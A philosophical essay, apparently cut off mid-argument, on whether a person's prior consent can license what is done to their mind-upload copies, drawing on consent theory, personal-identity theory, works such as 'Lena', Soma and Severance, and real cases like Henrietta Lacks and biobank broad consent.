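# Whether a person's consent can license the use of their copies

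## What consent does, and how copying a person complicates it

Mind uploading would copy a person's mind into a computer. A machine would scan the brain finely enough to record its neurons and their connections, and a program would run the result. Nobody can do this yet, but science fiction writers have long assumed that somebody will. In several of their stories, a person agrees to a scan, or to an operation that divides their own mind, and the copy, or the self cut off by the operation, then suffers the hardship. Does the person's agreement permit what is done to them? Moral philosophers and medical ethicists have written a great deal about consent, but mostly about cases where the person who consents is plainly the one who undergoes what was agreed to.

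In a hypothetical case, Ana signs a form at a records firm on Monday. In exchange for a fee, she allows the firm to make ten copies of her, have each do 1,000 hours of clerical work, and then delete them all. On Tuesday the firm scans her brain, she goes home, and the copies start work. Each remembers signing the form. After 50 hours of work, one copy refuses to continue, and the manager shows her the signature.

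Ana is the original, the person who existed before the scan and gave the consent. In this case, she also lives on in her original body. A copy is a mind that the firm starts from the scan, with the original's memories and character up to the moment of scanning. The manager's gesture has some force because the copy recognizes the handwriting and remembers thinking the fee was fair, but she also knows that the fee is in someone else's bank account.

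These questions matter only if a copy is someone who can be wronged, which depends on whether it is conscious. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, divides philosophers into those who think consciousness is essentially biological, so that no program could have it, and functionalists, who think the right causal organisation is enough. He leans towards functionalism, mainly because of a thought experiment in which tiny devices replace a person's neurons one at a time, each responding to its inputs exactly as the old neuron did. The person's behaviour never changes. Their consciousness must either vanish suddenly, fade out, or stay. If it vanished suddenly, a whole mind's experience would depend on one neuron or less. If it faded, there would be people with badly degraded experience who sincerely reported that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe, so he concludes that consciousness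 would stay, though he grants that the other outcomes are logically possible. Everything that follows assumes for argument's sake that copies are conscious. If the biological view is right, the copies Ana's firm bought are software without experience.

### Consent as a waiver

An act can be wrong even when everyone taking part consents to it. *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action* (Healey 2018) shows this with a case of two surgeons who freely agree to have sex with each other when both should be in the operating theatre saving a patient's life. Their consent means that neither can complain of the other, but it doesn't excuse them for neglecting the patient.

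On Healey's own, narrower account, someone who gives valid consent to an act cancels a duty that the other party owed her. That duty rests on her claim-right, which is a right that puts somebody else under an obligation to its holder. If I let you practise hairdressing on me, I release you from your duty to keep your hands off my head. If I let you burn a painting I own, I release you from your duty to leave my property alone. You then have a "directed permission", which means that you no longer wrong me by doing the act.

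Even when someone consents to an act, you may still wrong someone else by doing it. In another of Healey's examples, a woman lets a man eat her salad, but he has promised a third person that he won't. Her permission is valid, but eating it would still wrong the third person. Or the act may be wrong without wronging anyone, as burning the painting might be if it were a work of genius. You may also still owe a duty to the person who consented. A patient who agrees to either of two operations has waived her claim against being operated on, but her surgeon may still owe her the one he believes will be better for her.

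Ana's signature clearly cancels some of the firm's duties to her. Scanning her brain without asking would have wronged her, but she agreed to the scan. The firm is also relying on her signature to justify making a copy type through hour 51, and whether it can depends on who holds the claim against that treatment. If the claim is Ana's, she has waived it. If it is the copy's, Ana's consent is genuine but doesn't waive it, just as one person can't give permission to eat another person's salad.

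Healey argues against Michelle Dempsey's view that consent lets the other party disregard reasons that come from the consenter's well-being. Which of them is right makes little difference to Ana's case. On Dempsey's view, a man who agrees to take a punch lets the puncher disregard his pain, but not the blood that gets on a bystander's shirt. The tedium and dread at hour 50 affect the copy's well-being. If the copy and Ana are different people, Ana cannot consent to them for the copy under either theory.

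Healey deliberately leaves one gap in this. His definition allows a person to cancel duties owed to her "ward", as a parent does in agreeing to a child's operation, but he says that when and why anyone has that power is a difficult question. A firm that has to concede that the copy is a separate person will want to argue that Ana was something like the copy's guardian.

### What makes consent valid

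Valid consent requires more than a signature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the usual conditions in medicine: the person must have the capacity to decide, must decide voluntarily, and must have adequate information. A person can meet two of these conditions and fail the third. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that even a competent adult who agrees freely must understand what she is authorising.

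Suppose Ana is a sober adult, so her competence is not in doubt. Her consent would still not be voluntary if her employer had told her to sign or lose her job. In *Why does duress undermine consent?*, Dougherty (2019) argues that consent is invalid when someone extracts it by attaching a penalty to refusal, unless special circumstances make it valid. Offering Ana a fee is different, because turning it down would leave her no worse off than before.

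Most of the trouble lies in whether the person is adequately informed. People misunderstand far simpler documents than Ana's consent form. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports that many participants in drug trials don't grasp that they may get the placebo, or that the trial exists to produce knowledge rather than to treat them. Ana could read every line of her form and still think of the copies as something like files. She may not have thought about the fact most relevant to her decision, which is that ten minds will wake up on Tuesday, each remembering her plan to go home for dinner.

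The law has used three tests for how much a doctor must tell a patient: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what this particular patient would want to know given her own values. The first doesn't help Ana, because no profession has customs about copying people. Under the other two, she needs to be told about the waking up, but not about things nobody knows. Medical ethicists generally accept that a volunteer can give informed consent to an early trial whose side effects are unknown, and by the same reasoning the novelty of being a copy doesn't invalidate Ana's consent. But if the firm has run other people's copies, knows that many of them break down in the first week, and conceals this from her, her signature on the form counts for very little.

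### Scope and revocation

Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, defines the scope of someone's consent as the range of actions that they permit by giving it. If I lend you my car to fetch some shelves, for example, I have not agreed to let you drive it to the coast or to let your brother drive it. People can agree that someone has consented and still disagree about the scope of that consent. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, imagines letting a friend stay in her summer house, where it may be unclear whether the friend can bring a partner or a dog.

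Woodard describes three views of what determines the scope of consent. On the first, consent covers whatever the consenter intended to permit. The second adds that the other party must correctly understand that intention because she has communicated it. On the third, which Dougherty defends, scope depends on the evidence about how to interpret her, including evidence the other party had a duty to gather. Dougherty objects to relying on intentions because public meaning seems to take priority when the two conflict. For example, if I say "bring your dog" while picturing a golden retriever, and you own a Labrador, you may bring the Labrador.

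The accounts give different results for Ana if the firm sets her copies to transcribing recordings of emergency calls. This is a sort of clerical work, but Ana was picturing invoices, so if her intention sets the scope of her consent, the transcription falls outside it. On Dougherty's account, the scope depends on which interpretation is supported by the words, the setting and the firm's other dealings with her, and also on whether the firm should have checked. With this much at stake for the copies, it seems the firm should at least have called Ana. Woodard objects that the theory requires people to weigh so much (conventions, history, personality, the costs of inquiry) that it will settle few real disputes. The objection is fair, but some cases are easy on any theory. For example, an eleventh copy or a 1,001st hour of work would be outside the scope.

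A copy who refuses to keep processing invoices at hour 50 can't appeal to the scope of Ana's consent, because that is exactly the work she had in mind. The copy needs revocation, the power to withdraw consent so that what was permissible no longer is. If I lend you my car and ask for it back on Saturday afternoon, you have to return it, though you did nothing wrong by driving it that morning. Medicine is at least as strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, treating a competent patient who has changed her mind is normally impermissible, even if she repeatedly agreed to it before, and research volunteers may leave a study at any point.

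Some consent seems to be final. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, accepts that a gift can be irrevocable, but argues that consent to what others do to one's body never is. Sun takes a hard example from earlier work by Dougherty, in which a patient agrees to surgery without anaesthetic and midway through begs the surgeon to stop. Dougherty thinks the surgeon may plausibly carry on, because pain and fear have made the patient's refusal unsound. Sun thinks carrying on violates the patient. She thinks consent should be hard to give and easy to withdraw, because wrongly stopping is usually a much smaller wrong than wrongly carrying on, and because pain and fear are good reasons to withdraw.

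But whichever of them is right, the patient on the table is the one who signed, whereas Ana signed and her copy undergoes what she agreed to. On Wednesday Ana is at home with the fee and has no particular reason to withdraw consent. The copy has every reason to, but the firm will tell the copy that only the customer can revoke. The firm may also treat the scan as property that Ana handed over, and if scans are like gifts, even Ana cannot take it back. Revoking might not be kind to the copies either. If nine of them are content to finish and the firm can stop them only by deleting them, Ana's withdrawal would end their lives.

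### Three kinds of copying and splitting

In the case so far, Ana comes out of the scanner unharmed. Chalmers calls this nondestructive uploading, and describes a man named Dave who afterwards exists twice, as BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. Most people's first thought is that BioDave keeps the house and the friends, while DigiDave has some rights but not those. Ana's situation is similar. She and all ten copies remember agreeing, but she has the money in return for an afternoon, while the copies do 10,000 hours of work between them and are all deleted.

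A destructive scan kills the original. Chalmers describes one method, in which the brain is frozen and recorded layer by layer, and notes a widespread view that something like this will be feasible before other methods. If Ana had chosen such a scan, only the copies would remember Monday, and nobody could phone the original Ana about emergency calls. It would also be harder to say who benefits. The fee might go to her children. Or Ana might have wanted the scan for its own sake, as a way of carrying on after her body failed, in which case the copies who do the work are also its intended beneficiaries. Philosophers dispute whether Ana herself would survive. Chalmers describes an optimistic view on which she survives as the upload and a pessimistic one on which she has died and left a likeness behind. He is "genuinely unsure" which to accept.

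The remaining possibility is to divide a person without a scan. In the television series *Severance*, employees undergo an operation that gives them two separate streams of memory in one body, one for the office and one for everything else. If Ana had chosen this, her office self would become aware at her desk with no memory of Monday, and only the outside Ana would remember signing. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Severed Minds* points out that in the series only the outside self chose the procedure, and that the outside self gets all the benefits of the office self's labour. Both selves bear the physical effects of the work, such as a sore back, but the office self experiences only the working day.

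Ana's copies remember agreeing but don't have the body that signed, while the separated self has that body but doesn't remember agreeing. An argument that applies to one may therefore not apply to the other. Reminding a copy that it remembers agreeing is a serious argument, but saying the same to the separated self would be absurd. The reverse is true of pointing out that the signature is in their own handwriting.

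### The order of the questions

Someone judging between the firm and the copy can save effort by first asking the questions that could settle the case on their own.

1. What did Ana agree to, and when? If the form did not cover the work, or she had no real idea what she was signing, the firm loses and nobody needs a theory of the self. "Lena", a short story by the writer qntm, is about a brain scan that other people go on copying and putting to work. In the video game *Soma*, as Jenelle Salisbury recounts on the Blog of the APA, a man agrees to a scan for medical research without seeming to give the copy a thought.

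2. Is the copy the person who agreed? If she is, the signature is hers. If she isn't, the firm is holding a stranger to someone else's contract and must find another justification.

3. Does earlier consent bind a person who now objects? This arises even if the copy is Ana in the fullest sense, since people do go back on what they agreed to, and usually they may.

4. Could anyone have consented on the copy's behalf? Nobody could have asked her on Monday, because she did not exist. *Severance* is the best test of this, since the office self there cannot even remember a decision to which the firm might hold her.

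5. Has the copy herself agreed? She did, after all, work for 50 hours before she stopped. Medical consent need not involve a signature, and a patient who sits still while the nurse approaches with a syringe has ordinarily given it. *Pantheon*, an animated series about uploaded people, raises the same question about the work that such people do. The firm could say that by typing for 50 hours the copy agreed to type. Its difficulty is Dougherty's point about penalties. If she knew all along that a copy who refuses gets deleted on the spot instead of at hour 1,000, then her typing shows no more willingness than a signature at gunpoint.

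## What the original agreed to, and when: "Lena" and Soma

Ana signed on Monday and the firm scanned her on Tuesday, and the order matters. Suppose that on Wednesday, pleased with the fee, she signs a second form that lets the firm start twenty more copies from Tuesday's scan and put them on emergency calls. The second signature is as genuine as the first. But the new copies will wake up remembering Monday's form and the invoices, and nothing about emergency calls, because Ana hadn't heard of them when she was scanned. If the manager shows the copies Wednesday's form, they will recognize their handwriting but won't remember signing it.

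So a judge has to consider when each consent was given. Ana's copies remember agreeing to everything she agreed to before the scan, with the same reasons and understanding she had, but only she remembers what she agrees to or takes back afterwards. The date also limits what she could have known. Someone who agrees to a scan in the year scanning is invented has less information than someone who agrees twenty years later, and her copies will have just as little for as long as anybody keeps the file. The usual questions about scope and information therefore have to be answered separately for each permission.

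### Acevedo's enthusiasm

qntm published "Lena" in 2021 and wrote it as an encyclopedia entry from some decades in the future. The entry is about MMAcevedo, the first scan of a human brain that a computer could run without the simulation falling apart. The original is Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate, and researchers at the University of New Mexico scan him on 1 August 2031. The scan does him no harm. He becomes a celebrity for a while and lives until 2073.

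Acevedo was keen to be scanned, so his copies wake up in an excellent mood. Each one wants to know how much time has passed and which experiment he is in. If someone asks him to guess, he names one of two experiments that the laboratory had already planned, the earlier of which was scheduled for nine days after the scan. In the first run, the researchers stop the simulation after 7 minutes and 15 seconds because the copy asks them to.

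Over the next eighteen years, other research groups receive more than 80 duplicates of the file. Each has the express permission of Acevedo or, from 2043, of an organisation he founded. In 2049 it comes out that people have been sharing the scan widely and experimenting on it without permission. He tries to stop them, but American courts decide that he has no right to control how others use his brain image. It then becomes the most copied brain scan in the world. Copies pilot vehicles, operate warehouse and kitchen machinery and write business reports. Acevedo comes to think of the upload as the greatest mistake of his life and wants every copy deleted.

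If the scope of consent follows the consenter's intention, Acevedo's 2031 agreement licensed scientific experiments of the kind he knew about, in which he would be something between a subject and a colleague. It did not cover having a copy run a warehouse. Dougherty's account, on which scope depends on the available evidence, gives the same result. When a copy wakes up, he guesses which experiment he is in, and that guess is about as good evidence of what Acevedo had in mind as anyone could ask for. Acevedo also approved the duplicates one at a time, which suggests that he didn't think his 2031 agreement had settled the matter.

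Acevedo also knew very little. In qntm's story, he is scanned before the scandals and warnings that teach everyone what tends to happen to uploads. Most people scanned after that wake up disoriented and then terrified. Acevedo's ignorance doesn't invalidate his consent to the early experiments, just as a volunteer's ignorance doesn't invalidate consent to an early drug trial. But later uses are different, because a volunteer who accepts the unknown risks of a new drug in 2031 hasn't agreed to take it in 2060, when everyone else has read about the side effects and the people giving him the drug could explain them in five minutes.

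The operators in "Lena" do the opposite. They have found by trial and error that a copy cooperates best if they tell him it is the second quarter of 2033. An earlier date makes him suspicious because the simulation is too good, and a much later one makes him ask what has happened to the world. They tell him that the original Acevedo would normally be there to greet him but is overworked because the research has been so successful. When a task forces them to reveal the real year, they say that Acevedo is alive and enjoying his retirement.

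The point of the false date is to keep the copy inside the period that his willingness covers. In 2033 the work would still be early research, and Acevedo would still be approving each use, so a copy who believes the date has good reasons to help. The lie is also damaging evidence against the people who tell it. If they really thought that his agreement of 2031 covered menial work in the 2060s, they would have no need to hide the decade from him. (Whether the copy's own cooperation counts for anything when a lie produced it is a separate question.)

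Even with the lie, Acevedo's copies eventually stop cooperating. On menial work, a copy's performance drops after 200 to 300 hours of his own experience, and within another 100 hours he is in open revolt, so he lasts about seventeen days at most. Scans the industry made specially for such work stay docile for thousands of hours. If Ana's firm wanted its 1,000 hours from Acevedo instead, it would have to use up at least three copies of him.

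In the story's present, people treat a copy's revolt as a fault in the product, like poor battery life. Nobody treats it as revoking consent, although the researchers of 2031 did when they stopped the first run. A revolt barely inconveniences the operators, because they can start a fresh copy from the same file. Every copy begins from the morning of the scan, so the new one will be cheerful and remember nothing of the revolt, and his refusals never accumulate.

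Acevedo went on approving uses of the scan for years, and an operator might argue that this shows his enthusiasm was no passing mood. But he gave all of those approvals after the scan, and he changed his mind after it too. If the approvals count because they are Acevedo's, then so does his wish to delete every copy, which is more recent. The operator could say instead that only the Acevedo of August 2031 matters, since he is the one in the file. Then the later approvals don't count either, and the only consent left is a young scientist's willingness to take part in some experiments that autumn. I can't see a consistent reading of the record in which he agreed to his copies doing warehouse work. The operators rely on his enthusiasm and ignore everything he did afterwards.

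### Simon Jarrett agrees twice

Acevedo's copies at least remember wanting someone to run them, whereas the hero of *Soma*, a 2015 video game by the Swedish studio Frictional Games, remembers wanting medical treatment. The hero, Simon Jarrett, works in a Toronto bookshop. A car crash has killed his friend Ashley and left him with brain damage, and his doctors give him a few months to live. David Munshi, a graduate student, offers him an experimental scan. The researchers plan to load the scan into a computer program and use it to test possible cures quickly, according to the Blog of the APA.

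Munshi tells Simon that the scan will hurt about as much as having his picture taken. Calixto (2024) remarks in *It's Always Heads* that the scene doesn't register as horror on a first playthrough. After a flash, Simon wakes up alone in Pathos-II, a wrecked research station on the floor of the Atlantic, almost ninety years later. He eventually learns that he is a copy, running on a chip in a dead woman's body inside a diving suit. Munshi's reassurance was accurate for the man who got up from the chair and went home, but nobody had thought to reassure the copy.

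*Timeline of events in SOMA*, a fan-made chronology, dates the scan to 2 May 2015. On 20 May, Munshi and Simon met to discuss the resulting treatment plan, a change of diet and some exercise. Simon died on 1 June. At some point before his death, he agreed to let Munshi keep the scan for future research, so that it would be of some use and a part of him could live on. In TheGamer's account, Simon asked Munshi to keep the scan so that it might help others. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither quotes Simon. They agree that he gave permission after the scan, so the timing is fairly certain, but the scope of his permission is harder to establish.

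The copy remembers only the first agreement, which covered more than Simon probably noticed. If a running scan is conscious, every simulated cure was tested on a conscious Simon, including the cures that failed. Munshi seems not to have noticed this either. Frictional published several short stories on the game's website, and PillTime's *SOMA Short Stories* preserves copies of them. In one, Munshi, now in his seventies and retiring from a professorship, tells a journalist that he and his partner had thought of their scans as information and made them without really thinking about what they were.

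Simon therefore lacked a fact that any reasonable patient would want to know. Munshi is less to blame because nobody concealed it from Simon, but he was still uninformed, and it would be odd to hold a copy to their agreement when neither man had a copy in mind.

The copy lacks both the memory of the second agreement and Simon's reasons for making it. Simon gave the scan away because the treatment had failed and he was dying, and he wanted some good to come of it. On 2 May none of this had happened. The Simon in the file is frightened and hopes the treatment will give him another couple of decades, so he has no reason yet to leave himself to science. If someone showed him the permission, he could fairly say that he wouldn't have given it that morning.

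Simon's later permission covered "future research". According to the SOMA Wiki, his scan was one of the first and circulated widely among doctors and students, who learned and experimented on it. The permission could plausibly include that, at least for someone who thinks of a scan as data, as Simon very likely did. It is much harder to argue that it includes what happens to him in the game. A comet has killed everyone on the surface, and the station's artificial intelligence, the WAU, is trying to keep humanity going by any means it has. It puts Simon's scan into a corpse and switches him on without asking anyone.

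Simon's hope that a part of him would live on is a weak basis for claiming that he consented to what the WAU did, though a defender of the WAU could cite it. A dying man who says he would like to live on in some way hasn't agreed to do it in someone else's body at the bottom of the sea.

In the story about his retirement, Munshi thinks a revived scan would be something completely new that only thought it was Simon. If he's right, Simon on his deathbed was giving away someone else, and it isn't obvious that he had the authority to do that. Whether Munshi is right depends on what makes a person the same person over time.

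### The staff and the coin toss

The people on Pathos-II who survived the comet know they won't last long. Catherine Chun, an engineer there, builds the ARK, a simulated world small enough to launch into space, and scans her colleagues one by one to populate it. She doesn't pressure them. In "The Coin Flip", another of the stories PillTime saved, she tells Peter Strasky, a nervous dispatcher, that he doesn't have to go through with it.

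At first the staff understand well enough that the copy will have a wonderful time and they will stay where they are. They see a scan as a fancy photograph, or as a way of sending a twin to live in paradise. Then the idea spreads that each person has an even chance of waking up in the ARK. After his scan, Strasky takes off the helmet, finds himself in the same chair and weeps because he has "lost the coin toss". Baxter Rogers, an engineer, is furious and accuses Catherine of selling a lie. Robin Bass, a technician, whispers "please" over and over as the machine runs.

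The scan isn't random, because it always leaves the person who sat down in the chair and adds another person to the ARK. The one in the chair will always think they lost the coin toss, and the one in the ARK will always think they won. As Catherine says of the people in the chair, "They all lose." Tampere University's *The Ending of SOMA* accordingly calls the coin toss a false interpretation of the procedure.

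Mark Sarang, an analyst on the station, goes further with a theory he calls Continuity. He argues that the original and the copy are exactly the same self at the instant of copying, and only become different people as their experiences diverge. He concludes that if the original dies at once, the self has only one path left and will carry on in the ARK. Sarang kills himself after his scan, and others do the same. In the fans' chronology, 30 people at the station's main site had scans on known dates, and seven of them took their own lives.

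So the early volunteers gave informed consent and the later ones gave something much worse, even though the procedure, the chair and the engineer were the same. The later volunteers resemble patients who join a drug trial believing that its purpose is to treat them. Catherine knows what they believe. She tells Strasky not to get his hopes up, and tells Bass she wishes people wouldn't think of it that way. But she doesn't tell either of them outright that they are certain to still be in the chair afterwards, which is the one thing they needed to hear. If a doctor must tell patients what matters to each of them, her hints weren't enough, especially once people had started dying because of the mistake.

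In Soma, the mistake badly harmed the originals, but the copies in the ARK have little to complain about. They got what the originals had hoped for, and most of them presumably think the transfer worked. In "Lena", the copies suffer while the original goes home to his life. A defect in someone's consent therefore doesn't tell us whether it hurt the original or the copies.

Simon makes the same mistake with less excuse. He needs a stronger suit to survive in deeper water, and Catherine, by now a copy herself, suggests scanning him into one. He agrees, wakes up in the new suit and then hears his own voice from the old one across the room. When he gets angry, Catherine explains that a mind can be copied but not moved. Near the end of the game they both scan themselves into the ARK, and Simon again expects to go. According to Tampere University, Catherine knows that the coin toss is nonsense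 but uses it to keep him working. Simon had heard the truth and seen it for himself, so it's hard to say that he lacked the information, but he doesn't seem to have understood what he was agreeing to.

Some of the scans also ended up in places that no one had agreed to. Bass agreed only to the ARK, though she was confused about who would be going. Her scan was also put in a robot lying on the seabed, according to LP Archive's crew list. Other people never agreed to be scanned. The WAU copied workers while they sat in the station's pilot seats, operating machinery by remote control. Some of them got headaches or nausea and some passed out, but they didn't know they were being copied.

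One of the tie-in stories follows a copy of this kind, a robot copy of Gavin Finley who hasn't realised he is a robot. He helps a colleague restart the station's backup batteries, then walks back to the others and finds the human Gavin standing among them. While a colleague pulls out the robot's power cord, the human Gavin shouts at them to hurry up and kill it. His reaction is a reason to be careful about assuming that the original should speak for a copy when the copy's own consent is missing.

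### Brandon Wan's scan room

In Soma, Simon and Catherine do to a crew member called Brandon Wan roughly what the operators in "Lena" do to Acevedo. They need a security code that Wan knew, and Catherine has the scan she made of him for the ARK. They start him up in a simulated room and question him. He senses that something is wrong and panics, so they shut him down, change the setting and start him again.

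According to The Escapist's *Keep continuity in SOMA to finish the Theta cipher puzzle*, the player solves the puzzle by loading a simulation of the scan room and finding a recording of Alice, Wan's partner, so that Catherine can impersonate her. When Wan wakes up in the simulated room and hears what sounds like Alice, he gives them the code.

The scan room works on Wan for the same reason that telling Acevedo that it is 2033 works on him. It is the last place Wan remembers, and he was there willingly, among people he trusted. By rebuilding it, Simon and Catherine put him back in the moment of his consent and then use his goodwill for something else. He had agreed to a scan for the ARK, and on any account of scope that agreement does not cover an interrogation by someone pretending to be his girlfriend.

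The copies of Wan who panicked were frightened for the few minutes they existed. Each run starts from the same file, so the copy who gives the code doesn't remember the earlier ones, and Catherine could say that no harm was done. But even though deleting the earlier copies removes the evidence, Wan did object in those runs.

Catherine could better defend this by saying that they need the code to launch the ARK, which will be all that is left of humanity and will probably include another copy of Wan. That might well justify what they do. Most people would forgive a hiker caught in a blizzard for breaking into a locked cabin, but he'd be wrong to tell the police that the owner had invited him in. If Simon and Catherine are justified, it is because of the emergency, not because Wan visited the scan room in August 2103.

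### Cells, photographs and digital replicas

qntm has named two real people as sources for "Lena". The first is Henrietta Lacks, a patient at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore in 1951. Her doctors took a sample of her cervical tumour, and a laboratory there found that the cells would go on dividing indefinitely, which no human cells had done before. Laboratories all over the world still use them. Nobody asked her. She had, however, signed a form. Rebecca Skloot, in *The Immortal Life of Henrietta Lacks* (2010), reports that it allowed the hospital to perform whatever operations it thought necessary for her care and treatment. So there was a consent with a fairly clear scope, and growing her cells for other people's research fell outside it. Lacks died that October, and her family learned about the cells some twenty years later.

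The rulings against Acevedo also have a real counterpart. John Moore was a leukaemia patient whose doctor developed a lucrative cell line from Moore's spleen. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court held that Moore did not own the cells once they had left his body, but that he could sue the doctor for not disclosing his research and financial interests before the operation. On that approach, a patient has a right to know what is planned before he agrees but has very little control afterwards, and Acevedo would have lost in much the same way.

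The story's title comes from its other source, a photograph of Lena Forsén, who posed for *Playboy* in 1972. The next year, engineers at the University of Southern California scanned part of the centrefold to test their software, and the scan became the standard test image for a generation of image processing. Forsén had agreed to the photograph and to its appearance in a magazine, but the engineers didn't ask her about the scan. For a long time she didn't seem to mind, and in 1997 she attended an imaging conference as a guest. But in the 2019 documentary *Losing Lena*, she said it was time for her to retire from tech. In 2024 the IEEE Computer Society, a large professional body, stopped accepting papers that used the picture. Like Acevedo, she changed her mind decades after the event, but she got some of what she asked for and he did not, although nobody could recall the copies already in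 circulation.

Simon's gift of his scan to "future research" looks like what biobanks call broad consent. A biobank stores blood, tissue and medical records for studies that nobody has designed yet, so it can't describe those studies to donors. UK Biobank asked the roughly half a million people it recruited to agree to health-related research in general. The American rules on research with human subjects also allow broad consent, with conditions. The consent form must describe the types of research well enough that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow. If donors might not be told about each study, the form must also state this and add that they might have refused some of the studies.

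That warning deals honestly with an unknown future, and Simon would have benefited from one. But broad consent is acceptable largely because so little can happen to the donor. Someone could leak her records or do research she finds offensive, but she won't experience the study herself. The more a future use could hurt someone, the less it seems that a general permission should cover it, and the possible harms to a copy are almost unlimited.

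Lawmakers have been stricter about digital replicas, which are realistic computer-generated versions of a person's voice or appearance. California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, covers contract provisions that let a company use a replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person. Such a provision is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer negotiating the replica terms nor a union contract covering them. New York adopted a similar rule at about the same time. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that senators reintroduced in April 2025, would limit a living adult's licence to ten years.

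If these standards applied to minds, Ana's first form would largely meet them, because it gives the number of copies, the task and the hours. Simon's permission would fail because it is too vague. Under a ten-year limit, Acevedo's 2031 agreement would have lapsed by 2041, well before the unauthorised sharing came to light. Such a limit would have spared a great many copies, so the comparison with existing practice is useful.

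The comparison fails because those rules protect only the original. Lacks's cells and Forsén's photograph can't object to how they are used. If a studio makes an actor's replica perform a scene that she would have refused, it wrongs only her. A specific description of the use is a sensible safeguard in these cases because the person who signs is the only one with a claim. Ana's form could describe the work precisely and still leave out the consent of the ten people who do the typing.

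Withdrawing consent also works differently for copies. A donor who leaves UK Biobank can ask it to destroy her samples and stop using her data, and the difficulty is practical, since other researchers may already have some of the material. Acevedo similarly wanted every copy of his scan deleted, but if the copies are conscious, deleting the running ones would kill them, including any who had only just woken up and were looking forward to the experiment.

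## Is the copy the person who agreed? What theories of personal identity say

When the manager shows the copy the form, he is telling her that she signed it, not just that someone very like her did. For that to be true, the copy and the signer must be one and the same person, a relation philosophers call numerical identity. Van Cleave's *Personal identity* explains it with two red Corvettes that nobody could tell apart. They share all their qualities but are still two cars, so if one gets a parking ticket, the owner of the other owes nothing.

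The copy has Ana's mental qualities, but philosophers disagree about whether she is numerically the same person as Ana. There are several theories of what makes someone the same person over time, and they imply very different answers for the manager.

### Locke's criterion

John Locke set out his theory in a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. He held that you are the person who did some past act if you are conscious of having done it, which most readers take to mean that you can remember it from the inside. In his best-known argument, a prince's soul enters a cobbler's body, bringing all its memories of being a prince. Locke expected readers to agree that the man in the cobbler's body would now be the prince, and would answer only for what the prince had done. He called "person" a forensic term, meaning that we use it to decide who deserves reward or punishment.

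This helps the firm, since each of the ten copies remembers signing, but not an employer like the one in *Severance*. Locke imagined two consciousnesses sharing one body, one awake by day and the other by night, with no access to each other's memories, and thought they would be as distinct as Socrates and Plato. Bertha Alvarez Manninen, who teaches Locke with clips from the series, explains on the Blog of the APA that the office self and the outside self are the same man in Locke's sense, because they are one organism, but not the same person. On that view, only the outside self signed the agreement.

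The copy's memory is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Joseph Butler objected in 1736 that memory can't be what makes someone the same person, because you can only remember doing something if you did it. A copy would have the same vivid impression of the pen whether or not she was Ana. Locke himself saw no reason why one thinking being couldn't seem to remember another's actions as its own. Ana's copies have to trust a records firm, whereas Locke trusted in God's goodness not to let anybody suffer for such a mistake.

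Locke's criterion also has a logical fault. Van Cleave imagines a woman who at 50 remembers being 25, and at 75 remembers being 50 but nothing from when she was 25. By Locke's criterion, she is the same person at 75 as at 50, and the same person at 50 as at 25, but not the same person at 75 as at 25. That can't be right, because if a is b and b is c, then a is c.

### Psychological continuity without branching

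Philosophers in Locke's tradition fix this problem by appealing to chains of psychological links. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit starts from direct links, such as those between an experience and the memory of it, or between an intention and the action that carries it out. Two moments in a life are connected to the degree that such links hold directly between them. They are continuous if an overlapping chain joins them and each step in the chain has enough direct links. The woman of 75 has few direct links to herself at 25, but such a chain joins the two, so she is the same person on the psychological-continuity view.

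Ana's copies pass this test because a copy's first thought follows on from Ana's last thought before the scan. The trouble is that all ten of them pass it, and so does Ana. Olson's *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism* describes a simpler case, in which a machine uploads someone to two computers at once. Neither upload has a better claim to be the original, so if one is, both are. But if both are identical to the original, they are identical to each other, so the two uploads would have to be one person. They aren't, since one can be typing an invoice while the other refuses to.

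The usual solution is a no-branching clause. A later person is you if she is psychologically continuous with you and nobody else is at the same time. With ten copies running, none of them is Ana, so none of them signed. But the woman who went home is also a branch, so the clause rules her out too. It implies that Ana ceased to exist on Tuesday and that a new woman has her memories, her house and her fee. This woman didn't sign the form either, so it's hard to see how she could revoke it. In "Lena", Acevedo would have ceased to exist when the researchers ran his scan for seven minutes, and somebody else would have had the celebrity, the court cases and the regret. Olson adds that for all he knows Martians are scanning him now. On this view they could end his existence without anyone noticing, even the person who replaced him, which he finds hard to take seriously.

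A defender could add a second clause saying that you survive branching if you keep your old body. Olson agrees that this sounds right, but asks why the body should matter to someone who thinks people can survive a destructive scan without it. The only reason for either clause seems to be that it avoids an embarrassing result.

The no-branching clause would also give the firm a strange legal reason to scan the customer destructively and run only one copy. That copy would be Ana, so the signature would be hers. If a technician then started a second copy by mistake, the first copy would cease to be Ana because of an event in another room, and the firm would lose its consent.

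### Williams and Nozick on duplicates

Many philosophers think that whether a later person is you should depend only on the two of you, not on whether anyone else exists. Bernard Williams based his reduplication argument on an idea like this in "Personal Identity and Individuation" (1956–57). He imagines a man called Charles who wakes up with what seem to be Guy Fawkes's memories, which fit everything historians can check. If this could happen to Charles, it could also happen to his brother Robert on the same morning. They couldn't both be Guy Fawkes, and nothing would favour one over the other, so it would be sensible to say that both had become very like him. Williams concludes that we have no better reason to call Charles Guy Fawkes even if Robert wakes up as usual.

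By this reasoning, no copy is ever the person who signed, even if the scan killed Ana and there is only one copy, because a second copy is possible.

That argument may prove too much. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire cerebral hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy, and nobody doubts that the patient who wakes up is the one who signed the consent form. Yet a surgeon could conceivably transplant each half of a brain into a different body, producing two people with equal claims to be the patient. If a merely possible rival could defeat a claim of identity, it would defeat the epilepsy patient's too.

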